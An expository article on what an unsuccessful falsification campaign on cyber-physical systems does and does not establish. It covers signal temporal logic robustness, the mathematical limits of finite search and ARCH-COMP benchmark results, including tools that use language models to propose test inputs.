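# What an unsuccessful falsification campaign does and does not establish

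## What a falsification campaign is and what a clean result reports

Falsification is a testing method in which a program searches for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Such an input is called a counterexample. Engineers use falsification mainly on cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and robots, in which software and machinery act on each other over time. The search usually runs in a simulator, because tests on the real machine can be dangerous and a search may need hundreds of runs. A falsification campaign is one such search with a limited budget, normally a maximum number of simulations. A campaign produces a clean result if it uses up its budget without finding a counterexample.

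A counterexample needs little interpretation, because anyone with the same simulator can run the same input and see the requirement fail. A clean result, in which the search finds no counterexample, is harder to interpret. Concluding from it that the system is safe goes well beyond what the search did, as a worked example shows most clearly.

### The system and its inputs

For the purposes of the search, the system is a function. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

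$$\mathbf{x} = \mathcal{M}(x_0, u),$$

where $x_0$ is the state in which the system starts, $u$ is the input signal (a curve over time, such as the position of a pedal) and $\mathbf{x}$ is the set of output signals that the simulator computes. The search program needs no knowledge of what happens inside $\mathcal{M}$. It supplies inputs and reads outputs, which is what engineers mean by treating a system as a black box.

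The worked example is a car with an automatic transmission. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proposed it as a standard test problem, adapting it from a demonstration model by MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink. The inputs are throttle and brake, and the outputs are vehicle speed, engine speed and the selected gear. The car starts at rest, and the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It is also a closed loop, because the controller's choice of gear affects the car's speed, which then affects the next choice of gear. The controller here is ordinary switching logic. Other standard problems use a neural network instead, and a black-box search handles both in the same way.

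A throttle signal can take infinitely many shapes over 50 seconds, and no optimizer can search through the curves directly. The tester therefore chooses a scenario parameterization, which is a finite list of numbers, each with a range, and a fixed rule that builds the whole signal from them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven numbers between 0 and 100 to set the throttle at evenly spaced moments and three numbers between 0 and 325 to set the brake, with smooth interpolation in between. Every input the search can try is a point in the ten-dimensional box $[0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$.

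### The requirement and its robustness

The requirement also has to take a form that a program can evaluate. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about signals over time. Its smallest formulas compare a signal with a threshold. Larger ones join these with "not", "and" and "or", or attach a time window to them. The requirement in the worked case, which the field knows as AT1, is

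$$G_{[0,20]}\,(\text{speed} \le 120),$$

where $G$ stands for "globally": at every moment of the first 20 seconds, the speed is at most 120 miles per hour.

In addition to a true-or-false verdict, STL gives each run a number, called its robustness, to guide the search. The verdict alone could not guide it, because it is the same for every run that satisfies the formula. The program computes robustness from the smallest parts of the formula upwards.

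| Part of the formula | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | the speed at that moment is at most 120 | 120 minus the speed |
| not A | A is false | robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of the two values |
| globally A, in a window | A is true at every moment of the window | the lowest value of A in the window |
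| eventually A, in a window | A is true at some moment of the window | the highest value of A in the window |

Time windows follow the same rules as "and" and "or". *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "globally" as a series of "and"s along the time axis. With one sample every hundredth of a second, AT1 joins 2,001 comparisons with "and", and its robustness is the smallest of their margins. This equals 120 minus the highest speed the car reaches in the first 20 seconds.

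Two inputs from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, both with the brake at zero, illustrate robustness values. One sets the first three throttle points to 100 and the other four to zero. The third point falls at about 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already closing when the 20-second window ends. The car peaks at 119.6 within the window, and the robustness is about +0.42. The other input holds all seven throttle points at 100. The car reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, and the robustness is about −0.21, so this input is a counterexample.

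*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) states that positive robustness implies that the run satisfies the formula and negative robustness implies that it violates it. Zero robustness does not determine which is the case. For example, a car that peaks at exactly 120 has zero robustness under two versions of AT1. It satisfies the version written above but violates the one with a strict "less than" in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, the record of a yearly competition between falsification tools.

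The sign of a robustness value is more reliable than its size. Suppose a requirement combines AT1 with an engine limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute, and a run stays 2 miles per hour under the speed limit and 40 revolutions per minute under the engine limit. The minimum rule gives a robustness of 2, although the engine is proportionally nearer its limit than the car is. Size can also mislead when a requirement is about gears. A gear is a whole number, so robustness stays at fixed values such as 0.5 over wide stretches of the parameter space, and a run close to a violation can score the same as a run far from one.

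### The search and its budget

Falsification then becomes a minimization problem. The search looks for the point in the box with the lowest robustness and stops as soon as the value drops below zero. *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop. An optimizer proposes parameter values, a generator turns them into signals, the simulator runs, a monitor computes the robustness, and the optimizer uses that value to choose its next proposal.

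The nested minima and maxima make robustness a jagged function with many local low points, so most tools use optimizers that need no derivatives. Simulated annealing is a typical one, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives its rule. From the current point, the program takes a random step. If the new point is a counterexample, the search ends. If the new point has lower robustness, the program moves there. If its robustness is higher by $\Delta$, the program moves there with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes such moves less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the program accepts a step that raises robustness by 2 about 14 per cent of the time, which lets the search climb out of a local low point. Other tools fit a surrogate model, a statistical prediction of robustness that is quick to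 compute and based on the runs so far, and use it to choose which simulation to run next.

Simulation takes most of the time in a campaign, and some industrial models need hours for a single run. The competition allows 1,500 simulations per attempt and ten attempts per requirement, to reduce the effect of luck in randomized methods. Similar-looking results can still come from quite different budgets. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped at 100 simulations to save money, and one competing tool uses a single budget of 1,500 for all ten automatic-transmission requirements.

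### What a clean result states

Suppose a campaign on AT1 uses up its 1,500 simulations and finds nothing. Its result is then: 1,500 throttle-and-brake profiles from this ten-dimensional box, run from standstill in this Simulink model, and none took the speed above 120 in the first 20 seconds. In symbols, for the inputs $u_1, \dots, u_N$ that the search tried,

$$\rho(\varphi, \mathcal{M}(x_0, u_i)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

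where $\rho$ is robustness and $\varphi$ is the formula. There is nothing in it about any other input, model or formula.

On AT1, that statement can be true even though the model violates the requirement. Full throttle at all seven points is a counterexample in the box, whether or not a given search finds it. Uniform random sampling missed it in all ten of its attempts at the 2026 competition. A campaign consisting only of the near miss would also be clean, with a lowest robustness of +0.42. An engineer who saw that figure would presumably keep looking, but would have no reason to if the report said only "no counterexample found". This is a good argument for publishing the lowest value along with the verdict.

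A clean result is also harder to check than a counterexample. Khandait and colleagues re-run the counterexamples that competitors submit to confirm that the inputs are within the permitted ranges and violate the requirement. They could not confirm some of one tool's counterexamples, because the tool reads signals only at separate moments and ignores what happens in between. If a monitor instead passes runs that it should fail, the campaign ends with a clean result, and nothing indicates which input to re-run.

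The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave this limit its best-known wording when he wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The line follows from an argument about size, though readers often take it as a slogan. Dijkstra's university had a computer that could multiply two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ such multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who knows only the inputs and outputs can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the cases, and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that one has to look inside the mechanism and reason about its structure. In *On the reliability of programs*, he doubts that generating test cases automatically, which is roughly what a falsification tool does, will help.

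Cars differ from multipliers in how continuously they respond to their inputs. Dijkstra points out in *A position paper on Software Reliability* that a hammer's reactions are a continuous function of its inputs, so a user can learn from some blows how it will respond to others, whereas a typical program has no such continuity. A software-controlled car combines the two kinds of behaviour, since its speed responds smoothly to the throttle until the controller changes gear. How much 1,500 runs reveal about nearby untested cases depends on which kind dominates, and the list of runs alone is not enough to determine that.

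Ramezani and colleagues state that falsification cannot guarantee the absence of counterexamples. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows with further sampling when no failure appears, and that engineers deem a system safe after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances. The two positions are compatible, since confidence can grow without becoming a guarantee, but the second depends almost entirely on what counts as "adequate".

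Falsification differs from both formal verification and failure-rate estimation. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the model meets the requirement for every input in a stated set, so a successful proof also covers untested inputs. It needs a model that a proof tool can analyse, and for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Failure-rate estimation measures how often violations will occur, which requires a probability distribution over inputs. Falsification doesn't use one, so twenty seconds of full throttle from standstill counts as one counterexample whether drivers do it daily or never. Because an optimizer picks tests that seem likely to violate the requirement, the share of tests that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road.

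### From a clean result to "the system is safe"

Four inferences separate the list of passed runs from a claim of safety, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

A search tries only some points in the parameter space but has to represent all of it. The two AT1 inputs share six of their ten numbers and produce peak speeds about 0.6 miles per hour apart, yet one passes and the other fails. To extend a clean result to the untested points in between, a tester needs a proof or a known limit on how fast robustness can change between points. Random tests can support the weaker claim that the failure region (the set of parameter values that lead to a violation) is probably small. Khandait and colleagues remark that such probabilistic information matters most when a search has found no violation.

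The parameter space then has to stand for every situation the system will meet. In the AT1 set-up the brake has control points at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, so no point in the space describes a driver who taps the brake twice in ten seconds. The space also leaves out cars that are already rolling at the start. Ramezani and colleagues warn that too few control points can make a violating input impossible to generate. They also recall a steam-condenser model for which every tool in an earlier comparison failed to find a violating input, a signal that flips back and forth between the extremes of its range. A generator built to produce such pulses from a few parameters found a violation. Knowledge from outside the test, such as records of how people actually use the machine, helps fill these gaps, because more runs in the same space can't produce the missing inputs.

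Everything so far describes a simulation, but a safety claim is about a physical car. The transmission model has two continuous state variables, engine speed and vehicle speed. Hoxha and colleagues list sensor and actuator noise as a possible future addition, so the current benchmark has none. If the simulator understated the car's speed by 0.5%, the real car would exceed the limit on the input that passes in simulation with a robustness of +0.42. Only measurements on the physical car can show how large the simulator's errors are.

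Last, the formula has to capture what people mean by "safe". The car in the near miss exceeds 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes, when AT1 no longer limits its speed. The threshold comes from a benchmark in which Hoxha and colleagues suggest values from 120 to 200 miles per hour and point out that changing them changes how hard the problem is. A run can also satisfy a conditional requirement, "if A, then B", merely because A never happens. Dijkstra's position paper separates whether a program meets its specification, a formal matter that mathematics can in principle settle, from whether something that meets the specification suits the "unformalised and ill-understood environment" of its use. The second question is for people who know that environment, and more simulation against the same formula cannot answer it.

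## Mathematical limits: when a finite search can and cannot rule out a counterexample

When a search finds no counterexample at the tested points, the tester needs some knowledge of the system to extend that result to the rest of the parameter space. The number of tests required depends on what the tester knows.

### A second system that passes the same tests

Take a space with a single parameter $x$ between 0 and 1. A campaign runs $x = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$, and the robustness is 1 each time. A system with robustness 1 everywhere would give these results, but so would a system with

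$$\rho(x) = 1 - \tfrac{8192}{9}\,x^2\,(x-0.5)^2\,(x-1)^2 .$$

The product is zero at each tested point, so the two systems agree there. At $x = 0.25$ the second system has robustness −1, which is a violation. Because every factor is squared, the curve is also level at the tested points, so measuring its slope there would not reveal the violation.

The construction works for any finite number of tests. It multiplies together one squared factor per tested point, with the constant in front chosen so that the curve dips below zero somewhere between those points. The argument also holds for a search that uses earlier results to choose its next test. Such a search gets the same answers from both systems, so it chooses the same next points and stops with the same verdict. If that verdict is "no counterexample exists", it is wrong for one of the systems. The same is true of a randomized search, because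 the argument applies to each sequence of random numbers it might draw.

Platzer and Clarke prove a strong form of this result in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking*. It holds even if the algorithm can obtain derivatives of any order at each point, even if a violation counts only when it is large, and even if the function is a polynomial in one variable with rational coefficients.

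A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so the parameter space is finite and a search could in principle exhaust it. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) treats the inputs as a large finite set for this reason. But even with only 1,000 settings for each of its ten throttle and brake parameters, AT1 has $10^{30}$ possible inputs, so exhaustive testing is even less feasible than it was for Dijkstra's multiplier. A conclusion about all inputs therefore needs an assumption about how the untested inputs relate to the tested ones.

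### What a smoothness assumption buys

The most natural assumption is that similar inputs give similar robustness. Mathematicians make this precise with a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that robustness changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Divide the parameter space into equal cells of width $w$ and simulate the centre of each. If distance means the largest change in any single parameter, no point is further than $w/2$ from a tested centre. When every centre has robustness at least $m$, every point in the space has robustness at least

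$$m - L\,\frac{w}{2},$$

which is positive whenever $w < 2m/L$. A finite campaign then proves that no counterexample exists in the space.

In the one-parameter example, no point is more than 0.25 from a test, so three tests with a margin of 1 prove that there is no counterexample if $L$ is below 4. The polynomial that fails between the tests drops by 2 over a distance of 0.25, so its $L$ is at least 8 and the assumption that $L$ is below 4 excludes it.

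The number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose that each of ten parameters runs from 0 to 1 and that $m/L = 0.05$. The cells must be narrower than 0.1, so covering the space takes slightly more than ten cells per side, or about $10^{10}$ simulations. At one second each, they would take over 300 years. If $L$ refers to ordinary straight-line distance instead, the corners of a cell are $\sqrt{10}$ times further from its centre, and the count rises to about $10^{15}$. A budget of 1,500 simulations allows only two cells per side, which uses 1,024 of them. These could rule out a counterexample only if every margin exceeded $L/4$, a quarter of the largest change in robustness that the assumption allows across the entire space.

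The tester also has to know $L$ and can't get it from the campaign. With the AT1 parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the near miss and the counterexample from the worked example differ by a full unit in four throttle settings and by about 0.63 in robustness. $L$ is therefore at least 0.63, but robustness might fall far more steeply somewhere else. Platzer and Clarke note that it is not enough to know that some Lipschitz constant exists without knowing its value. Every polynomial on a bounded interval has one. Their version of the grid argument also subtracts the simulator's numerical error from the margin.

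Knowing only that very steep functions are improbable for the kind of system under test supports a weaker conclusion. Platzer and Clarke show that, in this case, the probability of a correct verdict approaches 1 as the grid gets finer. This result requires a probability distribution over the systems that engineers might have built, and I doubt that many testers could defend one.

### Switches and learned controllers

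Systems with several modes can violate the smoothness assumption. Suppose a controller changes gear when the car reaches a certain speed. One throttle profile brings the car just up to that speed and triggers the change, while a nearly identical one leaves it just short. From then on, the two runs differ by an amount that doesn't shrink as the profiles get closer, so no finite $L$ covers the jump. Many switches are harmless because a small change of input only makes them happen slightly earlier or later, but a black-box search doesn't reveal where the harmful ones are. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a search method designed for robustness functions with jumps and assumes continuity only locally.

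A neural network built from the usual continuous operations has a finite $L$, but a safe estimate of it may be too large to be useful. The simplest estimate multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. Five layers that each amplify a change by up to 10 give 100,000. If that factor applied directly to robustness, a margin of 0.5 would require cells $10^{-5}$ wide, or $10^{50}$ simulations in ten dimensions. The true constant may be much smaller, but establishing that requires a formal proof based on the network's weights. If the network chooses among separate actions by picking the highest score, its output jumps wherever two scores tie.

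### Convergence "in the limit"

Some search methods provably converge, meaning that the probability of getting arbitrarily close to the lowest robustness tends to 1 as the number of simulations grows without bound. Simulated annealing has long been known to converge for continuous functions on closed, bounded spaces and for discrete spaces. Abbas and Fainekos (2012), in *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties*, derived conditions under which it also converges when robustness is discontinuous.

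These theorems guarantee nothing about a fixed budget. If we make any convergent search spend its first 1,500 simulations on one harmless input, it still converges, because a limit doesn't depend on any finite number of opening steps. But with a budget of 1,500 simulations, it will never find a counterexample. The same reasoning applies to Bayesian optimization, which fits a surrogate model and picks the next run by weighing low predicted robustness against uncertainty.

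Uniform random sampling will almost surely find a failure region of positive volume eventually, but a finite search can still be likely to miss it. If the region fills a fraction $v$ of the search space, the probability that $N$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-v)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows for every positive $v$. With 1,500 samples, this probability is about 3 in 10 million if the region fills 1 per cent of the space, and 99.85 per cent if it fills a millionth. Convergence holds in both cases, so a tester who doesn't know $v$ can't use it to judge how likely the search was to miss a failure.

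Pedrielli and colleagues regard the lack of guarantees at a finite budget as a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures. Some finite-time guarantees do exist. Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski (2007), in *Simulated Annealing*, reformulate the method so that its performance is guaranteed after finitely many steps for any optimization problem on a bounded domain. This guarantee can't establish with certainty that no counterexample exists, because it also covers functions with dips too narrow for the search to hit.

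### How robustness can misdirect the search

In practice, the shape of the robustness function can make a search fail well before these theoretical limits matter. For example, the function has many local minima, and *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains that a search that descends too greedily gets stuck in one and misses a violating input elsewhere. Simulated annealing can climb out, but under the acceptance rule given earlier, with $\beta = 1$, the chance of accepting an unbroken climb of 20 units is $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. A campaign may therefore spend most of its 1,500 simulations in one small part of the space. The 2018 method counters this by dividing each input's range into regions and making the search try different ones. With the throttle and brake ranges each cut in half, there are four regions per time segment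 and 1,024 combinations over five segments.

Requirements about gears can produce flat stretches in robustness, where simulated annealing accepts every step with probability $e^0 = 1$ and the guided search becomes a random walk. One example is the requirement that a car that changes into first gear must stay in it for 2.5 seconds. Khandait and colleagues report that the team behind ATheNA, a tool that combines robustness with a hand-written score, gave robustness a weight of zero for this requirement. The hand-written score steers the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent. The team arrived at it by reverse-engineering the model, which a black-box search cannot do.

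The scale problem arises when a requirement combines quantities of very different sizes. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* illustrates it with the formula

$$G_{[0,30]}\,\big((\text{rpm} > 4000) \rightarrow (\text{speed} > 20)\big),$$

which requires the car to be moving faster than 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. An "if–then" statement is true when its condition is false or its consequence is true. The robustness at each moment is therefore the larger of $4000 - \text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed} - 20$, and the run's robustness is the lowest of these values over 30 seconds. The engine term runs into the thousands and the road-speed term into the tens, so the engine term usually decides the result.

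Consider two invented runs. Both satisfy the requirement, and in both the engine reaches its highest speed while the car is doing 70.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rpm while speed is 20 or less | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Highest rpm while speed is above 20 | 3,900 | 3,600 |
| Ordinary robustness | 100 | 400 |
| Robustness of the engine part, counted only while speed is 20 or less | 2,000 | 500 |

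Run A's robustness of 100 comes from the moment when the engine speed is 3,900 and the road speed is 70. The two terms are then 100 and 50, and the larger one counts. Any road speed up to 120 at that moment would give the same result, so the robustness doesn't reflect that a slower car would be nearer to a violation. The search ranks run A ahead of run B, but a violation requires high engine speed in a slow car, and run A is 2,000 revolutions short of that, compared with 500 for run B.

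ForeSee, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, avoids the problematic comparison by measuring the margin of one part of the formula and using only true or false for the other. If it measures the engine part, every moment at which the car is faster than 20 counts as infinitely safe and so doesn't affect the score. The last row of the table shows the result, and the search now ranks run B first. A negative value still means a violation. Measuring the road-speed part instead would not help here, because ForeSee would measure road speed only while the engine is above 4,000. That never happens in either run, so both would score infinity. Khandait and colleagues report that the tool therefore uses a tree search over the structure of the formula to explore different choices, and optimizes the inputs for each.

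Changing the units can make masking worse. In revolutions per hour instead of per minute, the threshold of 4,000 becomes 240,000, although the car and the requirement are the same. Whether a campaign finds a counterexample can therefore depend on the choice of units. Some researchers have tried replacing the minimum and maximum with multiplication and addition, but according to the bandit paper, this doesn't remove the problem.

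### Undecidability

The black-box argument does not apply to a tester who has the full equations of a system, but another limit does. The standard model for such systems is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, continuous variables that follow different laws in different modes, and rules for switching between modes. The safety question is whether any run of the automaton reaches a bad state. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) identified the kinds of hybrid automata for which an algorithm can always answer this question.

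An algorithm can decide safety for automata in which each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits, independently of the others, and gets a new value whenever those limits change. One example of rate limits is a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. A real tank breaks the condition about new values, because the water level does not jump when the valve turns. Without that condition, no general algorithm exists, even for automata whose variables are all ordinary clocks except for one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. Such automata can simulate machines with two counters, which can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that decided their safety would also solve the halting problem.

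Undecidability doesn't prevent a proof about a particular car, and two concessions make proofs easier to get: limiting the time span, as AT1 does with its 20 seconds, and tolerating small numerical errors. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) show in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* that the problem becomes much more tractable with both. Platzer and Clarke's own algorithm makes a similar concession. It either proves the system safe or finds that it is "fragile", meaning that an error below a small tolerance could make it unsafe, in which case an engineer would want to change the design anyway.

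### Finite tests that amount to proof

For software with finitely many internal states, a finite set of tests can prove correctness. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, work through the controller of a driverless freight train. It receives positions, speeds and obstacle warnings and issues a command to accelerate, coast or brake. Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, but the controller only checks conditions such as whether the train is above its speed limit. Those conditions sort all inputs into 28 classes, and the controller treats every input in a class alike, so the tests need only one representative input from each class.

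The controller's model has six states. Each test brings the software into a state in at most two steps, applies one input class, and then applies another input to check which state the software has reached. No test therefore needs more than four steps, and about 600 tests cover everything. Software that passes them all behaves exactly like the model for input sequences of any length.

The proof depends on a known limit on the number of states. A faulty program that counted its inputs and braked wrongly on the fifth would pass every four-step test, but it would need extra states to count. Allowing for hidden states makes the number of tests grow exponentially, so Eder and colleagues extract the number of states from the source code by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They also check that the program uses the same conditions as the model. The result covers the logic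 of that one software module. Eder and colleagues do not recommend complete test suites for whole systems, and some of the 600 tests involve sequences that no real train would produce, such as a sudden jump to the end of the route.

Continuous motion calls for a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. If the differential equation has Lipschitz constant $\ell$, two trajectories that start a distance $d$ apart are at most

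$$d\,e^{\ell t}$$

apart after time $t$. A verifier can simulate one trajectory and surround it with a tube of this radius, which contains every trajectory that starts within $d$. If the tubes cover all permitted starting states and none touches a bad state, the simulations are a proof. Platzer and Clarke show that a computable, finite set of points suffices when $\ell$ is known, once the verifier has also allowed for numerical error and for the gaps between recorded times.

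The number of simulations needed depends heavily on $\ell$. Suppose that the starting states fill an interval of length 1, the run lasts 20 seconds and the trajectories stay at least 1 unit away from the unsafe states. With $\ell = 0.1$ per second, distances grow by a factor of at most 7.4, and four simulations are enough. With $\ell = 1$, the factor is about 485 million, and the proof takes about 243 million simulations. The bound is exact for the equation $\dot{x} = \ell x$, whose trajectories separate that fast. It is far too pessimistic for $\dot{x} = -x$, where the constant is also 1 but the trajectories approach each other. A bound computed for the particular system can therefore greatly reduce the number of simulations. Mode switches make the proof more complicated, because a tube that straddles a switching threshold contains trajectories that enter different modes, and the verifier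 has to follow them all.

Such a proof also holds only for the starting states that the tubes cover. Platzer and Clarke examined a roundabout manoeuvre in which two aircraft on conflicting courses circle to stay at least 5 miles apart. Earlier researchers had verified it for flight paths that cross at right angles. When Platzer and Clarke allowed other angles, their program found flights that brought the aircraft within about 0.0016 miles of each other.

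## Benchmark experiments: how often searches miss violations that exist

Researchers measure how often a search with 1,500 simulations misses a violation in an ordinary engineering model, because theory does not settle the question. They run the search on a system with a known counterexample. Any run that finds no violation has therefore missed one, and the share of runs that find a violation is the search's sensitivity on that problem.

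### The 2026 competition

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition produces such counts. Khandait and colleagues report that eight tools took part in 2026, with uniform random sampling as a baseline. Besides the automatic transmission, the models include an engine's fuel controller, five cars following one another, a magnet positioned by a neural network, and a pacemaker. Each tool had the usual ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations per requirement. The teams ran the tools on their own machines and sent in the inputs they found. Tanmay Khandait then ran those inputs through a separate checker.

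The competition has a free input format, in which teams choose how to build their signals, and a fixed one, in which every signal is constant over equal segments. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded for some entries in the fixed format.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
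| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CC2: the gap between the last two cars regularly reaches 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| CC5: a conditional rule about two of the gaps | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

On AT1, random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA produced 30 clean results from up to 45,000 simulations, and all 30 were wrong. Random sampling's failure is easy to understand, because 20 seconds of input contain four throttle segments and four brake segments. If, for illustration, a violation needed all four throttle values in the top tenth of their range and all four brake values in the bottom tenth, a random draw would succeed on average once in 100 million tries. ATheNA's failure is more surprising, because its team had given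 it a hand-written score that rewards high throttle and low brake. Even with that score favoring the right corner of the parameter space, the search did not get close enough to it within its budget.

The tools' ranking changes from one requirement to the next, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. ForeSee, built to deal with the scale problem, missed CC2 in all ten runs, although random sampling needed only 12 simulations on average to violate it. Random sampling also beat ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS on AT6b, though ConBO-LS had to share one budget among all the transmission requirements. On the fuel-control requirement AFC33, however, ForeSee found a violation with its first simulation in every run, while random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA never found one. A search has no feedback before its first simulation, so that success must come from where ForeSee starts or how its team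 set it up.

### What a search gains from knowing the word "throttle"

GLLMPro also found a violation of AT1 with its first simulation in all ten runs. It prompts OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, given the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier tests. There are no earlier tests when the model makes its first proposal, so the success must come from the description and what the model learned in training.

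Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined this more closely with a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, published in September 2026. They used the free input format and a budget of 100 simulations, and gave a small model, GPT-5 nano, different versions of the prompt. The barest version listed ten numbered inputs with their ranges, and the only feedback was a robustness value for each test. With this version, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to violate AT1 and failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt also included the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the model succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. The expected explanation appeared in the reasoning of an open-weight model, which the researchers could read: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

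Names explain only part of the model's success. Without them, the small model still succeeded in nine runs out of ten, whereas random sampling with fifteen times the budget never did. On NNx, a requirement for the magnet, the model succeeded at the first attempt in every run, with or without names. It probably tends to choose tidy values such as the middle or end of a range, which random draws almost never produce. The transmission benchmark has also been public since 2015, so a language model may have been trained on it or on discussions of it. Comparing prompts with and without names can't distinguish this from a general understanding of cars, because the names would help with both.

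Meaningful names can also mislead a language model. On CC5, the small model succeeded in all ten runs without names but in only five with them. LLM-Falsifier's strongest version, which uses the larger GPT-5 mini, found a violation of the magnet's main requirement in only one run out of ten. Random sampling found one in every run, after 38.6 simulations on average. At that rate, random sampling would miss about 7 per cent of the time if limited to 100 simulations.

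Flooring the accelerator violates AT1, and any driver would think to try it. An older tool that receives only ten unlabelled numbers has nothing to steer it towards that input, so its clean result doesn't exclude even the failures that common sense would predict. An engineer can close much of this gap by testing the obvious extremes by hand before the search begins. Numerical search can also find such cases without a language model. CRLFal trains a controller to choose the inputs step by step, rewarding it according to which parts of a run bring a violation closer. It succeeded on AT1 in all ten runs, after 31 simulations on average.

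### Systems controlled by neural networks

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, tested whether falsification tools built for conventional controllers also work on learned ones. They took nine industrial models, including a cruise control, a parking system and a wind turbine, and replaced the controllers with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They then applied four search algorithms, two from the tool Breach and two from S-TaLiRo, to the most important safety requirement of each system. Each algorithm had 30 runs of up to 300 simulations. The researchers left out any system that had failed in 100 random simulations, which removed the easiest violations from the comparison.

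The contrast between the tools was sharpest on the fuel controller. With the original control logic, the two Breach algorithms found no violations, while the two S-TaLiRo algorithms found one in 9 and 11 of 30 runs. When a network trained with PPO replaced that logic, the Breach algorithms found a violation in 30 and 10 runs, and the S-TaLiRo algorithms found none. The better Breach algorithm needed fewer than seven simulations on average. A team that chose S-TaLiRo because it worked better on the original controller would have missed the new controller's violations in all 30 runs.

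Song and colleagues found that every algorithm failed to falsify at least one system that another could falsify. This can illustrate the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no optimizer is better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. Song and colleagues say it proves the theorem, but results from four algorithms on a few dozen controllers can't do that. All four algorithms failed to find a violation in some systems, such as the fuel controller with a network trained by another method, DDPG. The lack of violations in those 120 runs might mean that the controller is safe, or that all four algorithms share a weakness.

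Later results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The tool FReaK, which took part in the competition in 2024 and 2025, fits a simplified, nearly linear model to the simulations made so far. It calculates which behaviours that model can reach, finds the one with the lowest robustness, and tries the corresponding input on the real simulator. For a benchmark steam condenser controlled by a neural network, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists confirmed violations by FReaK in all ten runs in the free format, after 45 simulations on average. No other tool that tried found any. In 2026 the benchmark was unchanged, but FReaK did not take part and no violations were reported for the condenser. Someone who read only the 2026 tables could easily think that the condenser meets its requirement.

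FReaK's record also qualifies the finding that every algorithm has a blind spot. In the free format, it succeeded in all ten runs on 21 requirements across five models, including CC4, a requirement on the line of cars for which random sampling never found a violation. But in the fixed format, it missed one requirement on the same cars in three of ten runs, although five other tools reported success in all ten. A good record in one set-up is some reason to trust a tool's clean results, but a modest change in how the inputs are built can make the tool less reliable.

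### Manufactured benchmarks

Researchers have few public models on which to compare tools, partly because companies keep their own confidential. FalBenchGen is a program that generates such models. It takes an STL formula and input and output traces that satisfy the formula, then trains a recurrent neural network, a kind suited to signals over time, to reproduce how the outputs depend on the inputs. The network then serves as the system under test. A designer can in principle decide where the failure region should be and how hard it is to find by choosing a formula that describes a violation under particular inputs.

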